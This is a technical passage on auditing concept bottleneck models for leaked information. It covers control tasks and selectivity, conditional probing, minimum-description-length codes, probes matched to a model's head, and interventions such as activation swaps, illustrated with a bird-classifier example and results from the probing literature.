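The clean unit scores above 50% because coin flips often come out uneven. If three of the four red-winged combinations happen to get a "yes", answering "yes" for every red-winged bird is right three times in four.

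Each held-out factor is one of the 256 labellings, so selectivity on an assigned unit measures whether that factor is easier to read than a typical random division of the same combinations. This helps show how information is arranged in the unit, but it is a poor guide to whether the information is there.

### When low selectivity is evidence of leakage

A single unit can encode a factor even if a probe does nearly as well on random labels, which researchers often take to mean that the accuracy comes from the probe. The wing unit from the earlier examples outputs 0.01, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.99 for the four combinations of wing and beak colour. A decision tree with three thresholds predicts beak colour perfectly from this output. It can also fit all 16 possible labellings of the four combinations, so its control accuracy is 100% and its selectivity for beak colour is zero. An auditor who discounted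 the result for this reason would dismiss a leak of one full bit. The tree also has zero selectivity for wing colour, even though the unit clearly encodes it.

With one threshold, the tree averages 87.5% on the control task. Its selectivity is 12.5 points for wings and −12.5 points for beaks, where its accuracy is 75%. A clean hard wing unit has an even lower selectivity for beaks, −25 points, because it gets 50% on the real factor and averages 75% on the control. Both units have negative selectivity for beaks, so a zero or negative value does not distinguish the clean unit from the leaky one.

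The control accuracy itself does separate them. Write L for the control label, C for the assigned factor and D for the held-out factors that make up the combination. Because C and D together determine L,

I(U; L | C) ≤ I(U; D | C).

If the unit adds nothing about the held-out factors once its own factor is known, the right-hand side is zero, and the unit can't help predict the control labels either. So if a probe beats the true-factor baseline on the control task with fresh photographs, the unit must leak information that distinguishes combinations with the same wing colour.

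High control accuracy means something different for ELMo, because a word's vector is supposed to identify the word. There, it shows that the probe can turn legitimate information into arbitrary labels. An assigned unit is not supposed to identify a combination of factors, so the probe's ability to memorise can be used to detect leaked information about other factors.

This test is cleaner if each labelling assigns "yes" to exactly two of the four combinations with red wings and two of the four without. The true wing colour then doesn't help predict the label, and the baseline is 50%. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such labellings, few enough to run them all. Within each wing colour, every labelling follows the beak, the background, or whether the beak and background match, or the reverse of one of these. The random labels are therefore built from the held-out factors. An ordinary audit would miss a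 unit that leaks only whether the beak and background match, because the unit gives no information about either alone, but 20 of the 36 labellings include this matching pattern or its reverse for at least one wing colour.

With many factors, almost every photograph may have a unique combination of factor values, and the control task then amounts to shuffling labels. An auditor can avoid this by using the assigned factor and only two or three others at a time.

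### Where the argument fails

The argument depends on giving the probe only the unit under test. A probe given a whole bottleneck of three clean hard units can legitimately identify all eight combinations of their values. Even a linear probe can then reproduce 104 of the 256 binary labellings of those combinations, and a deep enough tree can reproduce them all. In this case, high control accuracy measures the probe's capacity, as in Hewitt and Liang's original interpretation, and is not evidence of leakage.

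Clean data splits are just as necessary. Combinations must occur in both the training and test data, but all photographs of a given bird must be in only one of the two. Otherwise, a flexible probe can identify a bird from a soft unit's value and output the label it memorised for that bird's combination. This can't happen with a clean hard unit, because it has only two values.

The third assumption is that the baseline is correct. An auditor who compared the clean unit's 68.8% with 50% would report a leak that doesn't exist. When the factors are correlated, the true wing colour also gives information about which combinations are likely, so the auditor must calculate the baseline for each labelling from photographs with reliable labels.

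Some researchers use the data split to prevent memorisation instead. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the characters in words, tests its linear probe only on words the probe wasn't trained on. Memorising the training words can't help the probe with new ones, so success shows that it learned something more general.

The equivalent for a unit is to hold out combinations of factors, but this can miss a leak. Suppose an auditor trains a steep logistic probe to read the beak from the wing unit, using only red-winged birds. The probe places its boundary between the unit's outputs of 0.96 and 0.99. For birds without red wings, the unit outputs 0.01 and 0.04, so the probe predicts "no black beak" for all of them and is right half the time. Its AUC on those birds is still 1, because 0.04 ranks above 0.01. Low accuracy on new combinations therefore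 shows that the code for the beak shifts with wing colour, but the unit may still leak.

### The case against selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe available. They call the choice between a representation that encodes a factor and a probe that has learned the task "a false dichotomy", because a probe can learn to predict a factor only if the representation has information about it. They therefore see no reason to prefer a probe that is bad at memorising. They also point out that part of knowing a language is remembering words, and that a rule favouring selective probes penalises this.

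They also object to the control task itself. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task is easier in that respect than real language. The best solution to the control task is a lookup table that returns the remembered tag for a known word and the most common tag for an unknown one. The complaint about ambiguity does not apply to an assigned unit, because a combination of factor values determines the held-out factor just as it determines the control label. The rest of the objection does apply, since a fully leaking unit has zero selectivity.

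In arguing for selective probes, Hewitt and Liang note that their network probe mistakenly tagged words such as "Systems" in a company's name as plural proper nouns more often than their linear probe did, perhaps because the network combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the network makes fewer errors overall, so the example is a reason to look for an even better probe. Both points can be right, because a better probe gives a better estimate of what information is present, but if it combines separate signals, it shows less clearly which distinctions the representation already makes.

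In place of a control task, Pimentel and colleagues propose a *control function*, which removes information from the representation. The *gain* is the information about the factor in the full representation minus what remains after the removal. They used it to measure what context adds to information about parts of speech, by comparing vectors from a multilingual version of BERT with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word wherever it occurs. For each estimate they trained 50 networks and kept the one that did best on validation data. The estimated gain from BERT was positive in only 5 of 11 languages, reaching at most 0.27 bits (in Korean), and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because the word, and so its fastText vector, can in principle be recovered from BERT's vector. They attribute the negative result to the difficulty of learning to do this from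 limited data. Even the best of 50 trained probes can therefore fall well short of the best possible one.

Rounding to 0 or 1 is a natural control function for a soft unit. The gain is then the information that making the unit hard would remove, which for the wing unit is the full bit about beaks. This control doesn't replace the true-factor baseline, because a hard unit's mistakes can also leak information.

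*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that the two approaches in this dispute, randomising the labels and randomising the representation, are equivalent ways to select a probe. It recommends using either one rather than the raw loss.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Accuracy on a control task depends partly on the representation, although Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn such a task. In their results, the same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task with ELMo's lower context-sensitive layer and 65.2% with the upper one. They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the lower layer. The lower layer was slightly ahead on the real task (97.2% against 96.6%), but the upper layer had higher selectivity.

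Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran into a sharper contradiction. Instead of training a separate probe, they put the probing question into the input of the language model GPT-2, behind a trained prefix, and read the answer from the model's own prediction of the next token. They compared this method with a network and a linear probe, on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

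| Method | Real task, GPT-2 (%) | Control, GPT-2 (%) | Real task, random copy (%) | Control, random copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Network probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst method by selectivity, with a gap of 19.80 points between real and control accuracy, against 40.81 for the linear probe. It is the best method when tested on a copy of the model with random weights, where it does hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.58%) and so seems to learn the least by itself. Li and colleagues resolve the conflict by rejecting the premise that control accuracy comes from the probe alone, because that accuracy collapses when the model's weights are random.

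That criticism is sound, but the random copy is also an uncertain test. Prompting works through the model's own layers, so scrambling them damages the method. Prompting's poor score on the random copy doesn't show how much it could learn by itself in a working model.

Subtracting the control score can also distort a result. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) found negative selectivity for two measures of sentence structure, because a linear probe could read word identity more easily than the true labels. For tasks scored by R², the control probe failed on words it hadn't seen, so its score was negative and selectivity exceeded the real probe's own score. Reporting both scores alongside the difference would let readers spot such cases.

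### Measuring effort by description length

Control tasks are partly meant to show how difficult it is for a probe to extract labels from representations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this more directly. In its setup, a sender who knows the labels transmits them in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the representations. Each label takes as many bits as the probe's log-loss on it, so better predictions make the message shorter. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

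Their *online code* does this without sending any weights. The two sides agree in advance on the kind of probe, the training procedure and the random seed. The sender transmits a first block of *t*₁ labels at log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of classes. Both sides train a probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels are through:

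L = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels *t*ᵢ + 1 to *t*ᵢ₊₁ | their representations), for *i* = 1 to *S* − 1.

Here *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *t*ᵢ examples and *S* is the number of blocks. A factor that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code.

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 birds, split into blocks that end at 10, 100 and 1,000. For wing colour, the first block takes 10 bits to encode. If the probe's loss is 0.1 bits per bird after 10 examples and 0.01 after 100, the other two blocks take 9 bits each, for a total of 28. For beak colour, if the probe is still at chance after 10 examples and reaches a loss of 0.1 bits per bird after 100, the total is 10 + 90 + 90 = 190 bits. A probe trained on all 1,000 birds might classify both factors perfectly, so its accuracy would not show this difference.

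Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a network of two hidden layers. On ELMo's plain word vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), but encoding the control labels took 302 kilobits and encoding the real ones took only 173. The gap was much wider on the first context-sensitive layer, with 515 kilobits for the control labels and 96 for the real ones. An alternative code, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results. On the plain word vectors, it pruned two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 units for the real task, and to 214 and 137 for the control. They report that accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order in eight of ten probe settings on these vectors, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten.

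For a leakage test, an auditor can compute the code length for each of the two probes used in conditional probing. The difference is the number of bits that the unit saves over the whole dataset. The online code also provides a simple significance test. If the held-out factor were a fair coin flip unrelated to the probe's inputs, any code fixed in advance would have a probability of at most 2^(−*k*) of saving *k* bits or more over one bit per label. A saving of 20 bits would happen by chance less than once in a million audits. The auditor doesn't need to compare against a control task to establish that such a leak is present.

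Code length grows with the dataset and depends on how the data is split into blocks, so code lengths are comparable only when the examples and blocks are the same. It also depends on the family of probe. Voita and Titov's ten settings were all networks with one or two hidden layers on ELMo's wide vectors, so the stability they found may not carry over to trees or to single units. A network that failed to find the sixteen hidden bands in a unit would produce a long code for them no matter how many examples it received, while a tree could produce a short one. A loss-capacity curve also depends on the family, but it shows how much capacity a probe needs, whereas the online code shows how much data it needs.

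## Matching the probe to the layers that read the units

A leak can affect a model's predictions only if the head uses it. An auditor who cares about those predictions therefore needs to know what a layer like the head could extract from the units, which may be far more or far less than a standard probe finds. A *head-matched probe* estimates this by predicting the held-out factor from the same inputs as the head, with the same kind of function and the same limits on weights and numerical precision.

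Each of these choices can change the conclusion about the wing unit. That unit outputs 0.01 or 0.04 for birds without red wings and 0.96 or 0.99 for birds with them. In each pair, the higher value means the bird has a black beak.

### One unit or the whole bottleneck

A logistic probe recovers almost no information about beaks from the wing unit alone, but a head usually reads many units together. Suppose the bottleneck also contains a clean hard unit that outputs *a* = 1 for red-winged birds and 0 for the rest. A linear head can then recover the beak exactly from *u* − 0.95*a*. Conditional probing makes the same subtraction possible by giving the probe the true wing colour. A linear probe on the single unit therefore underestimates the information about the beak that a linear head can recover by almost one bit.

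The subtraction works only if the second unit's output has little unrelated variation. If that unit were soft and its output drifted by 0.05 for unrelated reasons, the drift would hide a difference of 0.03. Conditional probing would then overstate what the head could recover, because it always supplies exact values.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a similar joint code in an animal classifier. Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true values of those two factors can't distinguish them. But a jointly trained encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" when it recognises a cat, and do the reverse for a dog. The head then compares the two. Havasi and colleagues write that a flexible head, such as a deep network, quickly learns patterns like this. A linear head can learn this one too, since comparing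 two numbers takes only a subtraction. (The inflexible part that they set out to improve is the encoder, which predicts each factor separately, and not the head.)

With enough units, a linear head may recover all the information that a linear classifier could use from the layer before the bottleneck. Many recent models compute their factor scores by applying one matrix, W_c, to a pretrained image embedding *f*(*x*), and their head applies a second matrix, W_f, to the scores. The prediction is W_f W_c *f*(*x*), which is equivalent to applying a single matrix to the embedding. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the *linearity problem*. They replaced the factor names with random strings of letters, and separately with terms from Roman law. The linear models still sorted images into 100 categories with over 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3%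 for a linear classifier on the embedding.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a condition under which this happens. If a linear classifier can separate the classes in an embedding of *d* numbers, it can very probably still separate them after the embedding is projected onto on the order of *d* random directions. A linear probe on all the units of such a model may therefore differ little from a linear probe on the embedding. It can recover a held-out factor even if no unit appears to encode that factor when tested alone.

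To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU between two linear layers in the encoder, though their abstract places the nonlinear layer after the factor scores. On the 100-category task, accuracy then fell by about 25 points, from 85.5% with relevant factors to about 60% with irrelevant ones. Guessing would give 1%, so their conclusion that the ReLU forces predictions to pass through the factors seems too strong. The ReLU prevents the two matrices from merging into one, but the head can still use any information in the scores.

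*Concept Flow Models* limits the head's inputs instead. It arranges the bottleneck as a tree in which each node makes one local decision from its own small set of units. According to the paper, keeping all *m* nodes separable with random directions would require on the order of *d* directions per node, or *md* in total. A matched probe for one of these nodes should receive only that node's units.

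If the held-out factor has its own unit, the auditor should give the probe all of the head's inputs except that unit. A probe for the beak factor, for example, could otherwise read it directly from the beak unit. Leaving that unit out tests what the head could recover about the factor from the other units, and the baseline is a prediction from the true values of those units' assigned factors.

### Linear heads and hidden layers

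If the unit's two outputs for red-winged birds are swapped, a black beak lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.96 for those birds but still raises it from 0.01 to 0.04 for the others. The clean wing unit then no longer helps a two-class linear head. If the head ranks black beaks correctly among birds without red wings, it ranks them wrongly among birds with red wings, and it always gets exactly one of the two comparisons across wing colours right. Its AUC is therefore 0.5 whatever its weights. The best logistic prediction is a constant, so the V-information is zero.

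A threshold at 0.025 classifies three of the four combinations correctly and misclassifies only the birds at 0.99. So the claim that a linear head gets nothing from this pair of units holds for log-loss and AUC, but not for accuracy.

A head with one hidden layer can predict the beak perfectly from the swapped unit. Black beaks have the unit's two middle outputs, so the head needs only two ReLU units, one to lower its prediction at each end. A network probe that finds the full bit is therefore accurate for this head, but it overstates how well a two-class linear head can predict the beak.

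For a deep head, a probe of the same depth gives only an upper limit on what the head can use from the units. If the head combines beak colour with other information, it must compute the colour in an early layer, whereas the probe can use all its layers to compute it.

### Heads with many output classes

A linear head with three or more classes can make distinctions that a two-class linear head cannot. For example, suppose a head's three logits are −306(*u* − 0.025), 0 and 306(*u* − 0.975). The head picks the first class at *u* = 0.01, the second at 0.04 and 0.96, and the third at 0.99, each with about 99% confidence. On the swapped unit, it picks the second class exactly when the beak is black. A logistic probe on any one logit finds nothing, because each logit is linear in *u* and the nonlinearity comes from comparing all three.

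Among *K* straight lines, which one is highest can change at most *K* − 1 times as *u* increases. A linear head for 200 bird species could therefore, in principle, divide one unit's range into 200 intervals. The sixteen-band code from the earlier probe test would need only 32 intervals. But to reach 99% confidence in the middle of each band, the head would need slopes spanning a range of about 90,000, which an ordinary penalty on the weights would prevent.

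*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies this problem in general. It defines a representation as *guarded* against a factor, for a class of probes V, if the representation's V-information about the factor is below some small ε. Researchers had assumed that once concept erasure hides gender from linear probes, a linear classifier trained on the erased representation for another task, such as judging sentiment, can't reveal gender through its predictions.

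Ravfogel and colleagues prove a restricted version of this assumption for tasks with two classes. Their theorem covers linear classifiers that can output only two fixed probabilities, one on each side of a threshold. Feeding the label from one of these classifiers into another gives a classifier of the same kind. A single classifier could therefore learn directly from the representation anything that the second classifier learns from the label.

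The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary logistic probes. A logistic probe gets zero bits about beaks from the swapped wing unit, so the unit counts as guarded for that class of probes. Yet a two-class head with a threshold at 0.025 produces a label that carries 0.311 bits about beaks, by the same calculation as for the one-threshold tree.

With more classes, the assumption fails completely. In their example, the points form one cluster in each quadrant of a plane, and opposite quadrants share the same value of the hidden factor, so a two-class linear probe extracts no information about it. A four-class linear head whose weight vectors point along the diagonals can identify the quadrant, and therefore the factor's value. They generalise this to any data that linear boundaries divide into *K* regions, each with a single value of the factor. For such data, the predicted class of some *K*-class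 head reveals nearly everything about the factor.

A matched probe for a many-class head should therefore have many outputs. One can train a softmax classifier with as many outputs as the head, assign half of them to "black beak" and half to "other", and add up the probabilities in each half. Unlike logistic regression, this probe can get stuck in poor solutions, so it needs to be trained from several starting points. Its score is an upper limit for a head trained on species, which will learn to separate the middle values only if that helps it tell species apart.

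### Weights, input form and precision

A linear head must amplify a difference of 0.03 to use it. To predict the beak from *u* − 0.95*a* with 99% confidence, the head's logit has to reach 4.6 at a distance of 0.015 from the midpoint. That requires a weight of 306 on the wing unit and −291 on the clean unit. Weight decay discourages such large weights because it penalises their squares during training.

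Suppose the four combinations are equally common and the auditor trains a logistic probe with scikit-learn's default penalty. With 1,000 birds, the penalty keeps the weight on the wing unit near 4. The probe still classifies every bird correctly, but its V-information is only 0.04 bits out of a possible 1. With 200 birds, the penalty also distorts the subtraction to about *u* − 0.88*a*, and the AUC falls to 0.75. An auditor who reports only V-information could therefore dismiss a leak that accuracy would reveal, and one with a small sample could miss it on both measures.

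The weights that the head needs also depend on the form of its input:

| Form in which the head receives the units | Weight on the wing unit | Weight on the clean unit |
|---|---|---|
| Wing unit as a probability | 306 | −291 |
| The same, with both units standardised | 146 | −146 |
| Wing unit as a logit | 6.5 | −50 |
| The same, with both units standardised | 26 | −25 |

Here "standardised" means rescaled to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Every row contains the same information, but a penalty that stops the probe from reading the beak in the first row may still let it do so in the last.

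An auditor may have to copy many details of the head. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), the head is a linear layer that receives standardised logits. Its training penalty falls 99% on the absolute size of the weights and 1% on their squares, which drives most of them to zero, and the designers tune the penalty's strength to get the sparsity they want. A probe trained on raw probabilities with ordinary weight decay would match this head badly. It would need much larger weights to read the beak from the wing unit, but it could also spread small weights over many units, which the sparse head can't do.

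It seems better to measure the total size of the head's weights and the number of nonzero weights for each class, and hold the probe to the same limits. Using the same penalty strength isn't enough, because its effect depends on the number of examples and the difficulty of the task.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that the form of the output can also affect a flexible head. In their synthetic task with three mutually exclusive factors, sigmoid outputs lowered the accuracy of a head with three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units from 95.9% to 89.5%. A similar network given the original features reached 99.3%. If the encoder were fixed, applying a sigmoid to its outputs would remove no information, because a sigmoid is reversible. The loss of 6.4 points would then come entirely from the head's failure to undo the sigmoid.

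The paper doesn't say whether they retrained the encoder after adding the sigmoid, but they probably did. They had trained the raw outputs to be close to 0 or 1, and over that range a sigmoid is almost a straight line from 0.50 to 0.73. Applying it to the trained outputs would be an almost linear change, yet they report that it severely transformed the task boundary. Retraining would explain this, since an encoder with sigmoid outputs has to push them towards the flat ends of the curve to get close to 0 or 1. The drop may therefore combine a change in what the units encode with a change in what the head can read. Freezing one encoder and training separate heads on its raw and sigmoid outputs would isolate the second effect.

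Rounding can also remove information before it reaches the head. In single precision, the 32-bit format that many networks use, the sigmoid of any logit above about 17 rounds to exactly 1. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart. The wing unit's difference of 0.03 would remain after this rounding, but bands only 0.003 wide would partly merge. The format has much finer steps near 0, so the same code could remain readable there. Auditors should therefore save the exact numbers the head receives, because recomputing the units in higher precision could reveal distinctions that are missing from those numbers.

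### Frozen, refitted and replaced heads

If the head will stay frozen, the auditor can examine that head alone rather than every head of its kind. A frozen linear head reduces the units to a few weighted sums (its logits), and nothing else in the bottleneck can affect the prediction. A flexible probe on the logits therefore measures how much the prediction could reveal about a held-out factor. If someone may refit the head, the probe should copy the head's design and training procedure. If someone may replace it, the probe should be as flexible as the most flexible replacement allowed.

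In their audit of bird classifiers, Saralajew and colleagues in effect refitted the heads. They froze each model, trained new linear classifiers to predict the species, and compared them with the model's own head. They defined three differences in accuracy:

- The *bypass gap* is the accuracy of the model's own head minus that of a linear probe on the soft factor scores.
- The *encoding gap* is the accuracy of the probe on soft scores minus that of a probe on the same scores made hard.
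- The *embedding gap*, which applies to concept embedding models, is the accuracy of a probe on the internal vectors minus that of the probe on soft scores.

They trained the models with two sets of labels. The per-image labels come from one annotator for each photograph. The per-species labels come from a majority vote, so all photographs of a species share them. The two sets agree for only about 82% of the pairs of photographs and factors. The table gives species accuracy in per cent:

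| Model and labels | Own head | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, per image | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Concept embedding, per image | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Joint bottleneck, per species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| Concept embedding, per species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

The concept embedding model has bypass gaps of 15.3 and 7.2 points. Its head reads the internal vectors, and a probe on those vectors nearly matches or slightly beats the head, so most of each gap comes from a difference in inputs. A person who looks only at the scores doesn't see everything the head uses. For this model, a head-matched probe has to read the vectors.

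The joint bottleneck model also has a bypass gap of 3.6 points with per-species labels. Saralajew and colleagues take this as a sign of some remaining dependence on other pathways, though they add that part of the gap may arise because the head was trained together with the encoder and the probe was trained later. But the head of a plain bottleneck receives only the factor scores, so there is no other pathway. If the head and the probe read the scores in the same form, the whole gap must come from differences in function class, training or regularisation. The gap is then a useful estimate of the method's own error, so a gap of three or four points in another model would be weak evidence of a bypass.

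Saralajew and colleagues rule out poor optimisation because the software gave no warnings and the probe on embeddings did well. But an optimiser can converge without warnings and still return small weights if the penalty is strong. The embeddings have 16 numbers per factor, so a probe on them can add up many small contributions without large weights. That probe's success doesn't show that the same procedure could amplify a difference of 0.03 in a single score.

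They also kept a linear probe as the only head while they varied the encoder. With per-species labels and no training on the species, the probe's accuracy was 72.1% when each score could depend on most of the image. It fell to 42.8%, 32.0% and 15.9% when each score could depend only on a patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, respectively. Adding joint training to the 33-pixel model raised the probe's accuracy to 55.0% but lowered the accuracy of the factors from 90.4% to 70.6%. This agrees with the earlier evidence that joint training pushes label information into the units.

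In the 33-pixel model without joint training, the probe did better on hard scores (46.0%) than on soft ones (42.8%). Thresholding can't add Shannon information, but it can make that information easier for a linear probe to use. A head that thresholded the scores internally could therefore use more information than the soft-score result suggests. All these probes predict the species label, so they measure only information about that label. A test for held-out factors would need its own probes and true-factor baselines.

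### The argument for matching

The case for a head-matched probe rests on three premises:

1. A leak changes the model's predictions only if the head's output depends on it.
2. The head's inputs, function class, weight limits and precision restrict what its output can depend on.
3. The best probe under the same restrictions can predict a held-out factor exactly as well as the best head under those restrictions could.

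If these conditions hold, a matched probe measures how well a head of this kind could recover the factor. The first two hold by construction when the bottleneck is the only path to the prediction, and the third holds if the copy is faithful. Most objections are to inferring a claim about the model from this measurement.

The head learned to predict the label, not the held-out factor, so it may never decode beak colour even if it could. It can also respond to beak colour without decoding it. If the head has a weight of 10 on the wing unit and the beak shifts that unit's output by 0.03, the logit changes by 0.3, which can move a prediction from 50% to 57%. A matched probe with the same weight limit would recover only about 0.1 bits about the beak, even if it also had access to the clean wing unit. A low probe score therefore doesn't rule out an effect on the prediction, and only an intervention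 on the unit can measure that effect.

A trained head is also not necessarily the best of its class. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, give an example of one that fell short. They trained networks to judge the sentiment of tweets, along with an adversary network that tried to predict the author's race from the same representation. Their race labels were estimates based on location and wording. The encoder learned to make the adversary fail, and after 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

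They then froze the encoder and trained a fresh network with the same design on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. For another task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, a fresh network recovered race with 63.1% accuracy. Overfitting doesn't explain the difference, because fresh networks also beat chance by 8 to 14 points on held-out parts of the original training data. The adversary belonged to the right class of functions, but training it against an encoder that kept changing had left it far from the best member of that class. Elazar and Goldberg conclude that one can't trust the adversary's score. The same caution applies to a head that doesn't use a factor now, because a refitted head of the same design may use it.

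Replacing the head creates a larger risk. The swapped wing unit gives a two-class linear head no usable ranking of beaks, so an auditor who matched the probe to that head and reported AUC would call the unit clean. If the designers later reuse the encoder with a 200-species head or add a hidden layer, the beak becomes readable without any change to the unit. A matched result therefore applies only to the head used for matching. The auditor should repeat the test after each change to the head, or match the probe from the start to the most flexible head that anyone may install.

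A privacy test should not match the probe to the head, because outsiders trying to learn a person's race or gender from stored unit values can use any model. Elazar and Goldberg's fresh network represented such an outsider, with only one hidden layer of 300 units. They tried to defend against it with larger adversaries and with several at once. On the sentiment task, larger adversaries didn't help, and five at once lowered the fresh network's accuracy only to 54.8%. With ten, the main task no longer trained. A privacy test should use the strongest probes the auditor can train, on fresh data and from several model families. Even if they all fail, the test shows only that those particular probes couldn't recover the attribute.

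### From the purpose of the test to the probe

The table gives a starting point for each purpose. In every row, the baseline is a probe of the same class that receives the true values of the factors assigned to the units.

| Purpose of the test | What the probe reads | Probe class |
|---|---|---|
| To check whether one unit encodes the factor in a simple form | The unit alone, as a probability and as a logit | Logistic regression, with a shallow tree for comparison |
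| To find any trace of the factor in a unit | The unit alone, then together with other units | Trees, boosted trees and networks, each tested on a planted leak |
| To learn what a frozen head could reveal | The head's logits | A flexible probe |
| To learn what a refitted head could extract | The head's inputs, in the same form and precision, without the factor's own unit | The head's function class, number of outputs and weight limits |
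| To prepare for a replacement head | The whole bottleneck, without the factor's own unit | The most flexible head that the designers would allow |
| To compare several encoders | The same type of output from each | One fixed class and training procedure for all |
| To protect private information | Everything that an outsider could obtain | The strongest readers available, freshly trained |

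## Testing whether the head uses what the probe finds

The model's own head may use little of the information that a head-matched probe can extract from the units. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task for which a property was useless and showed that a probe could still recover that property.

The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help. A small probe on the resulting sentence vectors still predicted the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Networks that had trained on the same amount of mixed data scored 80–83%. Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Networks that started from random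 word vectors scored only 61–64%, again whether or not their training data varied in tense. (The rule for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with the standard tense labels 89% of the time, so some other sentences probably got in.)

In a toy task on strings of letters, the networks even retained whether a string contained an irrelevant letter inserted at random. Smaller networks retained less. An assigned unit is far smaller than a sentence vector, so it probably retains less irrelevant information, though two soft units did retain some in the parity experiment.

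Information can be present in a language model without determining its output. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave small models prompts that assign a word to each of two keys, with filler text after each assignment, and then ask for the first key's word. They selected the trials on which Qwen2.5-3B answered with the wrong word and trained a linear probe on the model's final-layer state. With 256 tokens of filler, the probe recovered the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance.

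After a normalisation step, the model applies a linear map to that same state to score possible next words. The probe is therefore close to a head-matched one, yet the model's own head still produced the wrong word. Karim and colleagues call such information "present but not used". That is slightly too strong, because the information may have raised the right word's score without making it the highest. Testing this requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

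### Replacing a soft unit with its hard value

To test the wing unit this way, an auditor runs photographs through the frozen model and records the head's predictions. The auditor then rounds the wing unit's output to 0 or 1, leaves the other units unchanged and runs the same head again. Retraining the head would instead measure what a new classifier could extract from the units. Lockhart and colleagues and Saralajew and colleagues measured this when they compared soft units with hard ones, because they trained a separate classifier on each.

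If the predictions stay the same, the head does not use the unit's finer values on these photographs. If they change, the head responds to those values, but the size of the change can mislead. For example, the linear head that predicts beak colour from the wing unit, *u*, and a clean hard unit for wing colour, *a*, has the logit 306(*u* − 0.95*a* − 0.025). The table gives this head's probability of a black beak when *u* is the wing unit's own output, the hard value, or the average output for birds of that wing colour (0.025 or 0.975).

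| Red wings | Black beak | Own output | Hard value | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1% | 0.05% | 50% |
| no | yes | 99% | 0.05% | 50% |
| yes | no | 1% | 99.95% | 50% |
| yes | yes | 99% | 99.95% | 50% |

Given the hard value 1, the head assigns a probability of almost 100% to a black beak for every red-winged bird. It should predict 50%, because the hard value contains no information about beaks. But 1 lies beyond 0.99, the value that indicated a black beak, and never appeared in the head's training. The average log-loss rises to 5.5 bits, whereas losing the leak alone would raise it to only 1 bit. Substituting the average output avoids this problem because the average stays within the range of values used to train the head.

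A clean unit can cause a false alarm for the same reason. If it outputs 0.9 for every red-winged bird, rounding to 1 shifts the head's logit even though the unit leaks nothing. Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty. A unit may output 0.6 because the wing is in shadow, and a less confident prediction from the head may be appropriate for that bird. A leak through the unit's mistakes survives rounding, so the test can't detect it. The test also doesn't identify which factor the head responds to.

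### Swapping activations between matched inputs

An activation swap tests one held-out factor at a time. For beak colour and the wing unit, it works as follows:

1. Pair photographs of birds with the same wing colour but different beak colours, matching them on every other labelled factor.
2. Run both photographs through the encoder and save all the units' outputs.
3. Run the head on the outputs for the bird without a black beak, but with the other bird's value in the wing unit.
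4. Record the change in the head's logits, separately for each wing colour.
5. Repeat with pairs that also agree on beak colour, to measure the effect of all the other variation in the unit.

If the change is clearly larger when the beaks differ, the head's output depends on something in the wing unit that varies with beak colour. For a linear head, the change is the weight times the difference between the unit's two outputs. With a weight of 10, a difference in beak colour changes the logit by 0.3, while swapping in a value from a bird with the other wing colour changes it by about 9.5, so the beak has roughly 3% of the wing's effect. This comparison is more useful than a significance test, because even a trivial effect becomes significant with enough photographs.

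The results for each wing colour need to stay separate because opposite effects can cancel when averaged. If a black beak raises the unit's output for birds with one wing colour and lowers it for birds with another, a linear head's logit moves in opposite directions for the two groups, and the average change may be zero.

Labelled factors rarely cover everything that differs between two photographs. If most red-winged birds with black beaks belong to one species, the swap also carries over whatever else the unit encodes about that species. Synthetic data can avoid this problem. The benchmark *Measuring What Matters* includes images of robots with nine yes-or-no body parts, so a researcher can generate two robots that differ in only one part. With real photographs, it is safer to conclude only that the head uses something correlated with beak colour.

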